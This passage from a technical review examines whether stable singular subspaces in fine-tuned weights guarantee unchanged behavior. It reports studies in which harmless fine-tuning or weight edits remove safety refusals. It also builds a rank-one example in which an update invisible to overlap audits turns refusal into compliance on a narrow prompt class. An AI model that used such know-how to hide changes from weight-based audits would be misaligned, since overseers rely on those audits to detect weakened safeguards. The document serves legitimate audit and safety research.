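The average of these two rotations is (a + b)/(2(σᵢ − σⱼ)), and their difference is (a − b)/(σᵢ + σⱼ). Only the average has the spectral gap, σᵢ − σⱼ, in its denominator, so a small gap increases the average and leaves the difference small. With singular values of 1 and 0.98, a = 0.002 and b = 0, the output direction turns by 0.0505 radians and the input direction by 0.0495. Almost any small update would therefore rotate the input and output directions together when singular values are close. This explanation remains untested on He and Cao's models.

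Rotating the input and output directions together can also leave the matrix almost unchanged. If both sides rotate by 45° in the plane of two directions with strengths 1 and 0.98, the matrix changes by only 0.014 in spectral norm. If only the output side rotates, the matrix changes by about 0.77, because inputs in that plane now go to different outputs. The overlap is 1 in both cases if both directions are within the top k.

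He and Cao also found that disrupting the agreement between the two sides ruined the model's performance. But changing one side without the other breaks the base model's own pairing of inputs and outputs, so the result doesn't establish that the joint rotation carries what the model learned during fine-tuning.

### Evidence that high overlap reflects preservation

The strongest argument for treating high overlap as real preservation is that fine-tuning leaves the stable directions alone because they are already useful to the model. Yu and colleagues tested this on versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had fine-tuned on classification tasks. They replaced the fine-tuned singular vectors with those of the base model and kept the fine-tuned singular values. Accuracy barely fell, but it fell substantially when they used random vectors or set the vectors to zero instead.

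Swapping the top 30 vectors between BERT models fine-tuned for different tasks, including judging sentiment and whether a sentence is grammatical, did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy. Similar swaps in the attention layers also had small effects. The top vectors therefore seem to form during pretraining and to be useful for many tasks.

This stability varies with the training data. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues pretrained a small vision model, then fine-tuned it on the same images with either correct or randomly shuffled labels. The leading vectors stayed fairly stable with the correct labels but moved much further with the shuffled ones. This supports the idea that pretrained directions survive when they suit the task, though memorizing arbitrary labels may instead have required larger updates. The leading vectors also moved less during later training in models pretrained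 on more images.

The leading directions also affect a model's accuracy more than their share of the matrix would suggest. When Yu and colleagues removed singular directions one after another, accuracy fell quickly if they started with the strongest. If they started with the weakest, they could remove more than 90% of the directions in some tasks with almost no effect. This partly answers the objection that a top-k score ignores most of the matrix, since the ignored directions may contribute little to what the model currently does.

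Turkoglu and colleagues gave the same images to five satellite-data models before and after fine-tuning and measured how well each model preserved the similarities between its internal representations of image patches. The correlation between this measure and subspace overlap was 0.92. However, the study covered only five models, with overlaps from about 0.6 to 0.93, so it is weak evidence about how much can change when the overlap is 0.99.

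In language models, the most direct evidence comes from Jin and colleagues' experiments with the arithmetic card game. During SFT, accuracy on problems unlike the training examples (out-of-distribution performance) peaked early and then fell. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost accuracy, unless SFT had been too short or too long. Both the loss and the recovery correlated strongly with the rotation of singular vectors, while the singular values hardly changed. If rotation accompanies the loss of an ability, a lack of rotation is some evidence that the ability has survived.

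In that study's editing experiment, restoring earlier singular vectors strongly affected accuracy. When the singular values are almost constant, nearly all of the update must be a change in the vectors. Restoring every vector would therefore undo almost the entire update, so we would expect accuracy to change. The result rules out singular values as the cause but doesn't show that the leading vectors matter more than the others.

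### What these experiments leave untested

The swaps between BERT models also show a limit of the metric. The models were trained for different tasks, but their top 30 vectors are nearly interchangeable, so these vectors contain little information about which task a model has learned. Accuracy could survive the swap because the task-specific changes were outside the swapped vectors. The other 738 directions in each feed-forward matrix kept any changes from fine-tuning, and each model kept the output layer trained for its own task.

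Yu and colleagues also found no consistent or statistically significant relationship between singular-vector similarity and accuracy across their vision and language models. They attribute this to differences in training, as some models had high similarity only because fine-tuning had hardly changed them. Results from Turkoglu and colleagues are similarly mixed. On the crop classification task, CROMA reached 85.6% accuracy with overlaps of about 0.1, and another model, Tessera, reached 87.9% with overlaps of 0.72 in attention layers and 0.84 in feed-forward layers.

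Performance can also decline while the overlap stays high. Turkoglu and colleagues trained DINOv3 for 100 passes over a dataset of labeled photographs at twice the usual learning rate. Between the tenth pass and the last, its score fell from 78.0% to 74.0%, but the overlap was still 0.989 at the end.

Ge and colleagues report a larger loss. They fully fine-tuned an image classifier on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the other three, where accuracy was on average 17.8% lower than the pretrained model's. For the same four datasets, the overlaps in the attention matrices of ViT-Large were all at least 0.9958. The forgetting test probably used the same model, but the paper doesn't make this explicit. Full fine-tuning also changed the feed-forward layers, where Ge and colleagues did not measure overlap, so the forgetting may have arisen there. Even so, anyone who measured overlap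 only in the attention matrices would have missed it.

All of these outcomes are averages over ordinary test examples. A benchmark score doesn't change if a model obeys a hidden trigger phrase that none of the questions contain. A model could also start answering dangerous requests without getting worse at judging sentiment or classifying crops. The BERT experiment would need prompts that test these behaviors to support a claim about safety. Such tests are especially important for RLVR because it often rotates the leading vectors very little.

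Yu and colleagues' method, which trains only a block of coefficients, shows that new behavior can also arise inside a subspace that does not move. They applied it to DeBERTa, another language model, training a 300-by-300 block in each feed-forward matrix of the last two layers. The model averaged 86.7 on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning. It judged whether one sentence follows from another with 87.5% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers.

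Yu and colleagues also trained blocks of 200 weaker directions instead of the strongest ones, and the differences in accuracy were modest. Training a block that begins at the 101st direction leaves the top 32 unchanged, unless a weaker direction becomes strong enough to join them. A direction that contributes almost nothing to the base model can still become important once fine-tuning strengthens it or connects it to a new output, which complicates the earlier finding that removing weak directions does little harm.

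Ge and colleagues obtained an even higher score within fixed subspaces. In DeBERTa's query, key and value matrices, they kept only the leading directions that accounted for 95% of the squared Frobenius norm and trained the block of coefficients connecting them. The model averaged 89.5 on GLUE, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning. Both studies also trained a new output layer, which must account for some of the gain, and neither comparison includes a model with only that layer trained. But the models with trained blocks were about as accurate as fully fine-tuned ones, and subspace overlap would largely or entirely miss the changes those blocks made.

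## Why similar subspaces do not guarantee similar behavior

Models with trained blocks of coefficients learned new tasks while their leading subspaces stayed in place, so high overlap can't establish by itself that behavior is unchanged. The usual inference from one to the other runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning barely moved the top-k subspaces.
2. So each layer computes nearly the same function on the inputs that matter.
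3. So the network's outputs are nearly the same.
4. So its behavior is nearly the same.

The overlap score supports only the opening statement. Each inference after it needs a further assumption about the layer's inputs, the other layers, or how close the model is to making a different decision.

### Defining behavioral shift

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives reply y to prompt x, and π₁(y|x) the same probability for the fine-tuned model. For a distribution D of prompts, we can define the behavioral shift as

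S(D) = average over prompts x from D of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π₁(·|x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π₀/π₁) over replies that the base model would write. It is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

A small shift does guarantee similar behavior on the prompts in D. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome, such as a refusal, changes by at most √(S/2) on average, which is 10 percentage points for a shift of 0.02 nats. A large shift may be harmless, because a model that switches from "I can't" to "I cannot" changes its output distribution but still refuses. It therefore helps to report the rates of important outcomes as well.

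The choice of D can reverse the conclusion. If a narrow class of prompts makes up a fraction p of ordinary use, then

S(ordinary) = (1 − p)·S(rest) + p·S(narrow)

When p is 1 in 10,000, a shift of 4 nats on the narrow class adds only 0.0004 nats to the average. Safety training mostly concerns such narrow classes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised one Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 0% to 72.4%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell only from 85.4% to 85.2%.

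### From subspaces to a layer's output

A layer can keep its top-k subspaces and still connect inputs to outputs differently, as the 90° rotation showed, or change anywhere below rank k. How much this matters depends on the inputs the layer receives, which don't appear in the overlap formula. The average squared length of the change in output, ΔW·x, is

E‖ΔW·x‖² = tr(ΔW·C·ΔWᵀ), where C = E[x·xᵀ]

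Here tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), E is the average over the layer's inputs, and C is the second-moment matrix of those inputs. The formula follows from writing ‖ΔW·x‖² as tr(ΔW·x·xᵀ·ΔWᵀ) and averaging. For a unit vector b, bᵀCb is the mean squared component of the inputs along b.

If the update has singular values sᵢ and input directions bᵢ, the expected change is the sum of sᵢ²·(bᵢᵀCbᵢ). The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of sᵢ², so it matches the expected change only when the inputs are equally strong in every direction. Suppose two updates each have a single direction of strength 1, and the inputs have a mean squared component of 64 along one direction and 0.01 along the other. The updates have the same relative size, but their expected effects differ by a factor of 6,400.

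The same calculation applies to single weights. Setting the weight in row i and column j to zero causes a mean squared change in the output equal to the weight's square times the mean square of input j, so even a modest weight can be critical if its input is huge. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that zeroing particular single weights severely damages two OLMo models. In two other models, zeroing the largest-magnitude weights had no effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon depends on unusually large activations inside the network, not on weight size alone.

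Two orthogonal updates can still change the output in the same direction. Updates are orthogonal in the Frobenius sense if the products of their matching entries sum to zero. Suppose one update maps input direction v₁ to output u, and another maps a perpendicular direction v₂ to the same u. These updates are orthogonal, but both move the output along u for any input with positive components along v₁ and v₂. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on editing the facts stored in a model, warns that Frobenius orthogonality does not guarantee that other behavior is preserved.

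Stable subspaces would imply a stable layer if two more conditions held. The inputs would have to lie almost entirely within the top-k input subspace, and the block of coefficients connecting this subspace to the outputs would have to stay nearly constant. Yu and colleagues found that some models can lose most of their weak directions with little effect on accuracy, which supports the first condition for ordinary test questions but not for prompts that the tests leave out.

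A bound on the spectral norm of the update requires neither condition. The change in a layer's output is at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖ for every input x, common or rare. High subspace overlap does not imply such a bound, because overlap does not measure the size of the update.

### From one layer to a decision

Changes in one layer alter the inputs of the next. If a layer has base matrix W and update ΔW, and its input changes from x to x + δ, its output changes by ΔW·x + (W + ΔW)·δ, so later layers can amplify or shrink an earlier difference. For a plain stack of layers, *Beyond LoRA* (2026) bounds the total output change by a sum of products of spectral norms. Each product includes one norm from every layer, either that of the base matrix or that of its update, with at least one from an update.

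A simple case gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose there are L layers, every base matrix has spectral norm s, every update has spectral norm e, and the only nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. The bound on the change in output, as a multiple of the input's length, is then

sᴸ·((1 + e/s)ᴸ − 1)

With 32 layers, s = 1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.37. With s = 2 and e = 0.02, the updates are the same size relative to the base matrices, but the bound is about 1.6 billion. The formula leaves out the residual connections and normalization in real transformers, and actual changes are usually far below such worst cases. Still, a guarantee that holds for one layer can become useless over a whole network.

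The change matters if it is large enough to alter a decision. A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is a margin. Guo and colleagues define a refusal margin at the start of a reply as the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens. Lowering this margin by 2 has little effect if it was 20, but switches the preferred answer from refusal to compliance if it was 1.

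The choice on a given prompt is guaranteed to stay the same only if the largest possible change in the margin is smaller than the margin itself, and subspace overlap measures neither quantity.

### A rank-one update with perfect overlap

The following example has perfect overlap and a large behavioral shift. Let the base matrix W have σₖ = 5 and σₖ₊₁ = 3. Choose an input direction v perpendicular to the k leading input directions, and an output direction u perpendicular to the k leading output directions, both of length 1. Then fine-tune the matrix to

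W̃ = W + uvᵀ

The update has strength 1 and does not act on the leading directions. The largest singular value outside the top k was 3, so by Weyl's inequality it is now at most 4. This is still below 5, so the top k directions and their singular values are unchanged, and the overlap is 1 on both sides. If a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has k = 32, leading singular values of 5, and values of 1 for all those below σₖ₊₁, its Frobenius norm is about 70 and the relative update size is 1.4%.

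Now suppose the layer's output affects whether the model complies or refuses. The margin in favor of complying, m, rises by 1 for each unit of output along u, and the probability of complying is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). On a narrow class of prompts, the input has a component of 8 along v, so the output moves by 8u. If the margin was −3, it becomes +5, and the probability of complying rises from 0.05 to 0.99. Inputs with no component along v produce the same output as before.

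If the narrow class makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts and the rest have no component along v, the averages look like this:

| Quantity | Narrow class | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared output change, tr(ΔW·C·ΔWᵀ) | 64 | 0.0064 |
| Behavioral shift in nats | 4.58 | 0.00046 |
| Rise in the probability of complying | 0.95 | 0.00009 |

The input-weighted measure detects the change when C comes from the narrow class, but barely does when C comes from ordinary prompts. It therefore improves on overlap only if the auditor already has prompts from that class.

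A component of 8 is not extreme. Many transformers normalize a layer's inputs so that their entries have a mean square of about 1. A vector with 4,096 entries then has a length of about 64, and a component of 8 accounts for 1.6% of its squared length. However, ordinary inputs would typically have a component of around 1 in a randomly chosen direction, so their margins would shift by about 1. To avoid this shift, fine-tuning has to find a direction in which inputs from the narrow class have a large component and most other inputs have a component near zero.

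Ordinary training can favor updates outside the leading directions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that RLVR improves reasoning while rotating the leading subspaces less than SFT does.

### Small differences over a long reply

The example concerns one token choice, but a reply contains many. If two models choose the same next token 99.9% of the time, independently at each position, they have about a 37% chance of agreeing on all of the next 1,000 tokens (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99% agreement, the chance is about 0.004%. After the first disagreement, the models continue different texts, so their later choices can differ more.

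The KL divergence between two distributions over whole replies is also the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the base model's replies. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

A model that samples its tokens rarely writes the same long reply twice, so different text does not necessarily mean different behavior. Most differences in tokens may be between synonyms. But an average over tokens gives no extra weight to the few that matter most, such as those that determine whether a reply begins as a refusal or an answer.

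### Why updates of equal size can have unequal effects

The expected output change stops at a single layer. A second measure covers the whole network by asking how the probabilities of replies respond to each parameter. Put all the model's parameters in one long vector θ, and let Δθ be the change from fine-tuning. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½·Δθᵀ·F·Δθ, where F = E[g·gᵀ] and g = ∇ log π₀(y|x)

The vector g contains the rate at which each parameter changes the log-probability of reply y. The Fisher information matrix, F, is an average over prompts from D and replies from the base model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to study how fine-tuning weakens safety. Because F depends on the prompts, a parameter change can have almost no effect on the model's replies to math questions but a large effect on its replies to harmful requests.

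The eigenvalues of F measure how sensitive the model is to updates in different directions. Springer and colleagues show that an update of length η in a random direction has an expected effect of η²·tr(F)/(2n), where n is the number of parameters. This equals half of η² times the average eigenvalue. For an update of the same length along the most sensitive direction, the effect is half of η² times the largest eigenvalue. If a model has 8 billion parameters and all its sensitivity is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the second update has 8 million times the expected effect of the first.

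Measurements suggest that sensitivity is concentrated, and more so for refusals than for science answers. Guo and colleagues estimated F for blocks of a model's weights, using 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27% for science. Both figures come from small samples and leave out every eigenvalue beyond the 64th, so they don't show how concentrated F is as a whole.

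The approximation holds only for small changes. In the rank-one example, it gives a shift of 1.45 nats on the narrow class, while the true shift is 4.58. The base model gave refusal a fairly high probability, so its probabilities moved slowly during the first part of the change and much faster once the margin approached zero.

Training can also reach sensitive directions that it seemed likely to avoid. Springer and colleagues consider a fine-tuning gradient that starts almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety but turns as the parameters move. If it turns toward the sensitive directions fast enough, then early in training the movement along them grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows at least with the fourth power. Their claim that the damage is inevitable depends on conditions that include this turning, which they did not measure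 in a language model because it would take too much computation.

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler score of the form ΔWᵀFΔW, flattening each update into a vector and compressing it with a random projection. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated datasets that made two small models harmful from those that did little damage. One exception was a set of 100 harmless examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They suspect that intruder dimensions make a Fisher matrix computed from the original model less reliable.

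In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared several such measures on a small image classifier. They pretrained it on pictures of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained in a quadratic fit.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the digits | 0.96 |
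| Fisher-weighted size of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (Euclidean distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues found that large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, while small ones sometimes did. The change in outputs predicted forgetting much better, even though they measured it on a different task from the one the model forgot. The relationship was weaker in their language models, with an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. So even a direct measurement of behavior on one set of prompts does not reliably predict behavior on another.

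### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, even a small update trained on a few examples can't stay local. They define spillover as half the mean squared change in a model's outputs on an evaluation distribution, which can be any set of inputs whose outputs the fine-tuning was not meant to change.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a model whose outputs depend linearly on its parameters:

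- Gradient descent moves the parameters only along combinations of the gradients at the training examples. The space of these combinations is the fine-tuning tangent space.
- To correct errors of total size ‖r‖ on those examples, the parameters must move by at least ‖r‖/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of gradients.
- Suppose that moving one unit in any direction within the tangent space changes the outputs on the evaluation distribution by at least γ, in root-mean-square terms. This γ is the tangent-space overlap.

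Multiplying the last two quantities gives the result, up to a constant c:

spillover ≥ c·(γ·‖r‖/σ)²

For nonlinear models, the proof has to show that the gradients hardly change during training. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the gradients vary smoothly and that the initial errors are small enough for the parameters to stay close to their starting values, a setting known as the lazy regime. Researchers usually use this regime to prove that training succeeds, but Awasthi and colleagues use it to prove that the side effects can't vanish.

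The size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior, as two fine-tuning runs on a linear model with two parameters illustrate. Training on the input (100, 0) to raise its output by 1 changes the parameters by (0.01, 0), which also raises the output by 1 for every other input whose first entry is 100. Training on the input (1, 0) to raise its output by 1 changes the parameters by (1, 0), a change 100 times as large, but does not affect the output for inputs of the form (0, z).

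For a single linear layer, the gradients depend only on the inputs, and γ² is the smallest mean squared component of the evaluation inputs along any direction in the span of the training inputs. The calculation uses the same matrix C as before but not the singular vectors of W, so two layers with completely different leading subspaces could have identical spillover from the same inputs and errors.

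Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a small network with one attention layer. They drew training and evaluation inputs from two populations that shared anywhere from none to all of their main directions, then changed the labels of a few training inputs. Spillover increased as the populations shared more directions. Penalizing parameter movement reduced it substantially, but spillover stayed large when the populations overlapped strongly.

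In another test, spillover grew as the evaluation inputs moved farther from the training inputs, contrary to the intuition that only nearby inputs should change. Part of this growth comes from the test's design, because the distant inputs were also larger and a linear model's output changes in proportion to its input.

The theorem applies to squared error, while language models usually train on the log-probabilities of tokens. It also becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ comes from the least affected direction in an ever larger tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues offer the theorem as a plausible explanation for cases in which narrow fine-tuning changes a language model broadly, and say that more detailed experiments on real models are needed to confirm this.

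### Tests of similarity scores for activations

Researchers have more thoroughly tested a related inference that uses representations, the activations a layer produces for a sample of inputs, instead of weights. Because representations depend on the inputs as well as the weights, we might expect comparisons of them to track behavior more closely than comparisons of weights alone.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examined three scores for comparing two layers' representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs have similar representations in each layer. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds combinations of units that correlate across the two layers. Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to match the other as closely as possible.

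One test removed the weakest principal components, the directions in which activations vary least, from the last layer of BERT. It measured how many had to be removed before each score showed a difference larger than that between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA reached this threshold only after 97% of the components were removed. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

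Ding and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each score and differences in accuracy across many models and layers.

| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Sentiment classifier on activations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and components removed | Sentiment classifier on activations | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
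| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The scores tracked large differences well, such as those between early and late layers. They were much less reliable for models that performed similarly on ordinary inputs but differed on unusual ones, which is closer to the problem an auditor faces. The most encouraging result is in the third row, which covers 100 models that started from the same pretrained BERT and whose accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the scores from ordinary sentences only, but the scores still contained some information about how the models handled the unusual ones.

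Metrics that compare activations have weaknesses similar to those of subspace overlap. CKA depends mostly on the largest singular values of the activations, so it misses changes in weaker directions. Scores based on canonical correlations are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, so they can be perfect even when the singular values differ arbitrarily.

CKA can also change when a model's function barely changes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA values they had chosen in advance, while the models' function stayed almost the same.

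These scores have a theoretical defense. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) connects several of them to how well a linear readout can extract information from the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they are equally useful for reconstructing the input. Under this definition, similarity guarantees similar performance on every task whose answer is a fixed function of the input.

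That guarantee concerns the information available in a representation, but behavior also depends on how later layers use it. Guo and colleagues studied a Llama model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. On harmful prompts, its middle and late layers still contained a growing refusal signal, but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it. Replacing the final layer's activations at the start of the reply with those of the safe model restored 97% of the original refusal margin.

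Conversely, representations can change while measured behavior stays nearly the same. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on helpful and harmless conversations and tracked the shape of their activations. In three models that had not previously been instruction-tuned, the shape changed considerably while the refusal rate stayed at 2–3%. Next-token probabilities did change, so the mismatch arose partly because refusals were the only measure of behavior.

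Direct tests on weights are rarer. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) trained a network to predict how training faults, such as a wrong learning rate, would change the weights of small classifiers. They compared the predicted changes with the real ones, both in weights and in how the resulting models behaved on test inputs. Within a single classification program, the cosine between predicted and real weight changes had a typical rank correlation of 0.34 or 0.24 with behavioral similarity, depending on the version of the method. Across the nine test programs, the correlation was about −0.1. On four of the nine, random weight changes of the same size as the predicted ones came closer to the real behavior than the predicted ones did.

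## Large behavioral changes with little change in the weights

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning while barely rotating the leading singular subspaces of its weights. Other training has changed how models write code, refuse requests or answer everyday questions, with weight changes that look small or unremarkable on some other measure. Of the studies below, only the reinforcement learning study measured subspace rotation directly. The others measured the size, location or direction of the weight change, so each supports a narrower claim.

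### Better reasoning with little rotation

Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after SFT or RLVR. For each weight matrix, they calculated the principal angles between the old and new top-k subspaces on both the input and output sides. These angles determine the subspace overlap. After RLVR, the angles were consistently small and the singular values were nearly identical to those of the starting model. SFT rotated the subspaces substantially more and changed the singular values more. The paper plots the angles without stating them in degrees, and it gives no accuracy figures for the starting models, so its evidence is more precise about geometry than about how much behavior changed.

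Two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B, one with SFT and one with RLVR, perform similarly on math, but their subspaces rotated by different amounts. Rotation therefore doesn't measure how much a model has improved at the trained task. It may be more closely related to the side effects of training. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained with reinforcement learning transfer better to new tasks than those trained with SFT.

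Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern beyond math and code. The leading subspaces also rotated only slightly in six models trained as agents, for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping, and in two Llama models trained on human preferences.

### Why RLVR might leave the leading subspaces in place

Zhu and colleagues begin their explanation with the way reinforcement learning updates a model. Because it learns from replies that the model has just written, each step keeps the new output distribution close to the current one. Many algorithms also penalize KL divergence from a reference model. Even without that penalty, a common technique called clipping, which restricts how far one update can change a token's probability, limits the divergence. If a step changes the output distribution by at most K nats, the change in the parameters is limited to approximately

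‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Here μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix among the directions in which the update moves.

This limit applies to a single step, but steps can add up. If they all point the same way, the total divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, so 1,000 steps of a millionth of a nat each could produce a divergence of about 1 nat. Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model rose steadily in a run without a KL penalty.

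Zhu and colleagues then argue that the structure of a pretrained model determines the direction of these limited steps. In their account, RLVR avoids high-curvature directions, to which the outputs are most sensitive, and moves along low-curvature ones, which lie mostly outside the leading singular subspaces. They use Wedin's theorem to conclude that these subspaces can then rotate only a little. But the limit on parameter movement is weakest in the low-curvature directions. With K at a millionth of a nat, the limit is 0.0014 when μ is 1 and 0.14 when μ is 0.0001. A limit on output changes therefore can't by itself explain why the weights move so little.

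Measuring curvature in a large reasoning model takes too much compute, so Zhu and colleagues used what they called "principal weights" as a substitute. To find them, they rebuilt each weight matrix from only its leading singular directions and took the largest entries of the result. RLVR changed these weights less often than expected by chance. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR, updating only some of its weights. The table gives average accuracy on four math benchmarks.

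| Weights that training could change | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| The half with the highest principal scores | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| The other half | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The principal weights were the less useful half, but only by about 1.5 points. RLVR could still work reasonably well when it had to use them.

Rounding is the last part of the explanation. Models commonly store weights in bfloat16, a number format in which neighboring values differ by about 0.4% to 0.8%. A change smaller than half that spacing disappears when the weight is stored. RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights exactly unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of this apparent sparsity disappeared.

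Rounding also complicates the result on principal weights. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, so a typical update to a weight is about that size. A weight of 0.001 needs about four such updates in the same direction before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.02 needs about 60. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would appear to change less often even if training applied updates of the same size to every weight.

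To test whether the pretrained structure steers the updates, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what the layers compute. They randomly rotated the internal coordinates of the attention part and compensated for the rotation in the next matrix. In one layer they also reordered the attention heads. After RLVR, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those in an ordinary run. Agreement fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

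They regard this as strong causal evidence for their account. However, rotating the coordinates changes what each matrix entry does, so the same functional update would fall on different entries and the agreement between positions would drop anyway. The experiment shows that the positions depend on how the weights are arranged, but not that RLVR avoids the leading directions.

A simpler explanation for the small rotations is that RLVR makes smaller updates, since developers usually run it at a much lower learning rate than SFT. Results from the preference-trained models also suggest this. Their subspaces were stable too, but DPO and SimPO train on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so training on replies the model has just written can't directly explain that stability. Comparing SFT and RLVR at equal update sizes would help separate the effect of the training signal from that of the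 learning rate.

### A coding gain from a 0.003% change

Supervised training can also change behavior with a tiny update. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on successful coding sessions by a stronger model. In their own test setup, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, rose 5.8 points, from 63.3% to 69.1%. The gain is 8.4 points if measured from the 60.7% that NVIDIA, the base model's developer, reports, but that comparison is not like-for-like.

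In the matrices that Sandha and colleagues trained, the relative update size was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.003%, and fewer than 3% of the individual weights changed. They do not report subspace overlap, but perturbation theory can be used to estimate it. The 32 attention matrices changed by a combined Frobenius norm of 0.010, or about 0.0018 for a typical matrix. If the spectral gap at the cutoff is at least ten times that, or 0.018, the overlap must be at least 0.988.

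The training method had to account for the same rounding that makes RLVR updates look sparse. LoRA normally trains its update at high precision, and rounding occurs only when a developer merges the update into the released weights. Rounding removed about two-thirds of the norm of an update this small. Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the combined weights at every training step, so that they measured errors on the same weights they would release.

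They also trained a control model with ordinary LoRA on the same data, in the same order and with the same learning rate, and rounded it only after training.

| Model | Tasks passed | Completion claims that were correct | Sessions that repeated a failed step | Relative update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.3% | 69.7% | 45.4% | 0 |
| Ordinary LoRA, rounded at the end | 63.5% | 68.5% | 37.6% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
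| LoRA with rounding during training | 69.1% | 75.5% | 36.8% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two updates were the same size, but only one raised the score, so even an exact measurement of their size would not have shown which model had improved.

The size of the difference, an average of five tasks per run over four runs, is less certain. Sandha and colleagues also chose which of four checkpoints to release by testing them on part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which favors the released model on that benchmark. Gains on their other coding benchmarks were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.7 points.

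The probabilities of individual tokens also changed very little. Late in training, the log-probability of the stronger model's actions had risen by about 0.0005 nats per token. But these small increases add up over a session, which can involve dozens of actions. Over 64 actions of 79 tokens each, roughly typical of the training data, the total increase is 2.5 nats, which makes the whole sequence about 12 times as likely.

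### Refusals return while a weight edit stays in place

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instruction data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

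| Model | Original | After the edit | After the edit and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% |

Refusals had largely returned, but fine-tuning had undone little of the edit to the weights. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the signal that the edit had removed from the weights came back. After SFT, the average was 1.0%, and no model exceeded 1.9%. (Their headline figure of 0.4% also averages in runs with a different training method and a different edit.) Across all 20 runs, how far the behavior recovered did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit fine-tuning undid.

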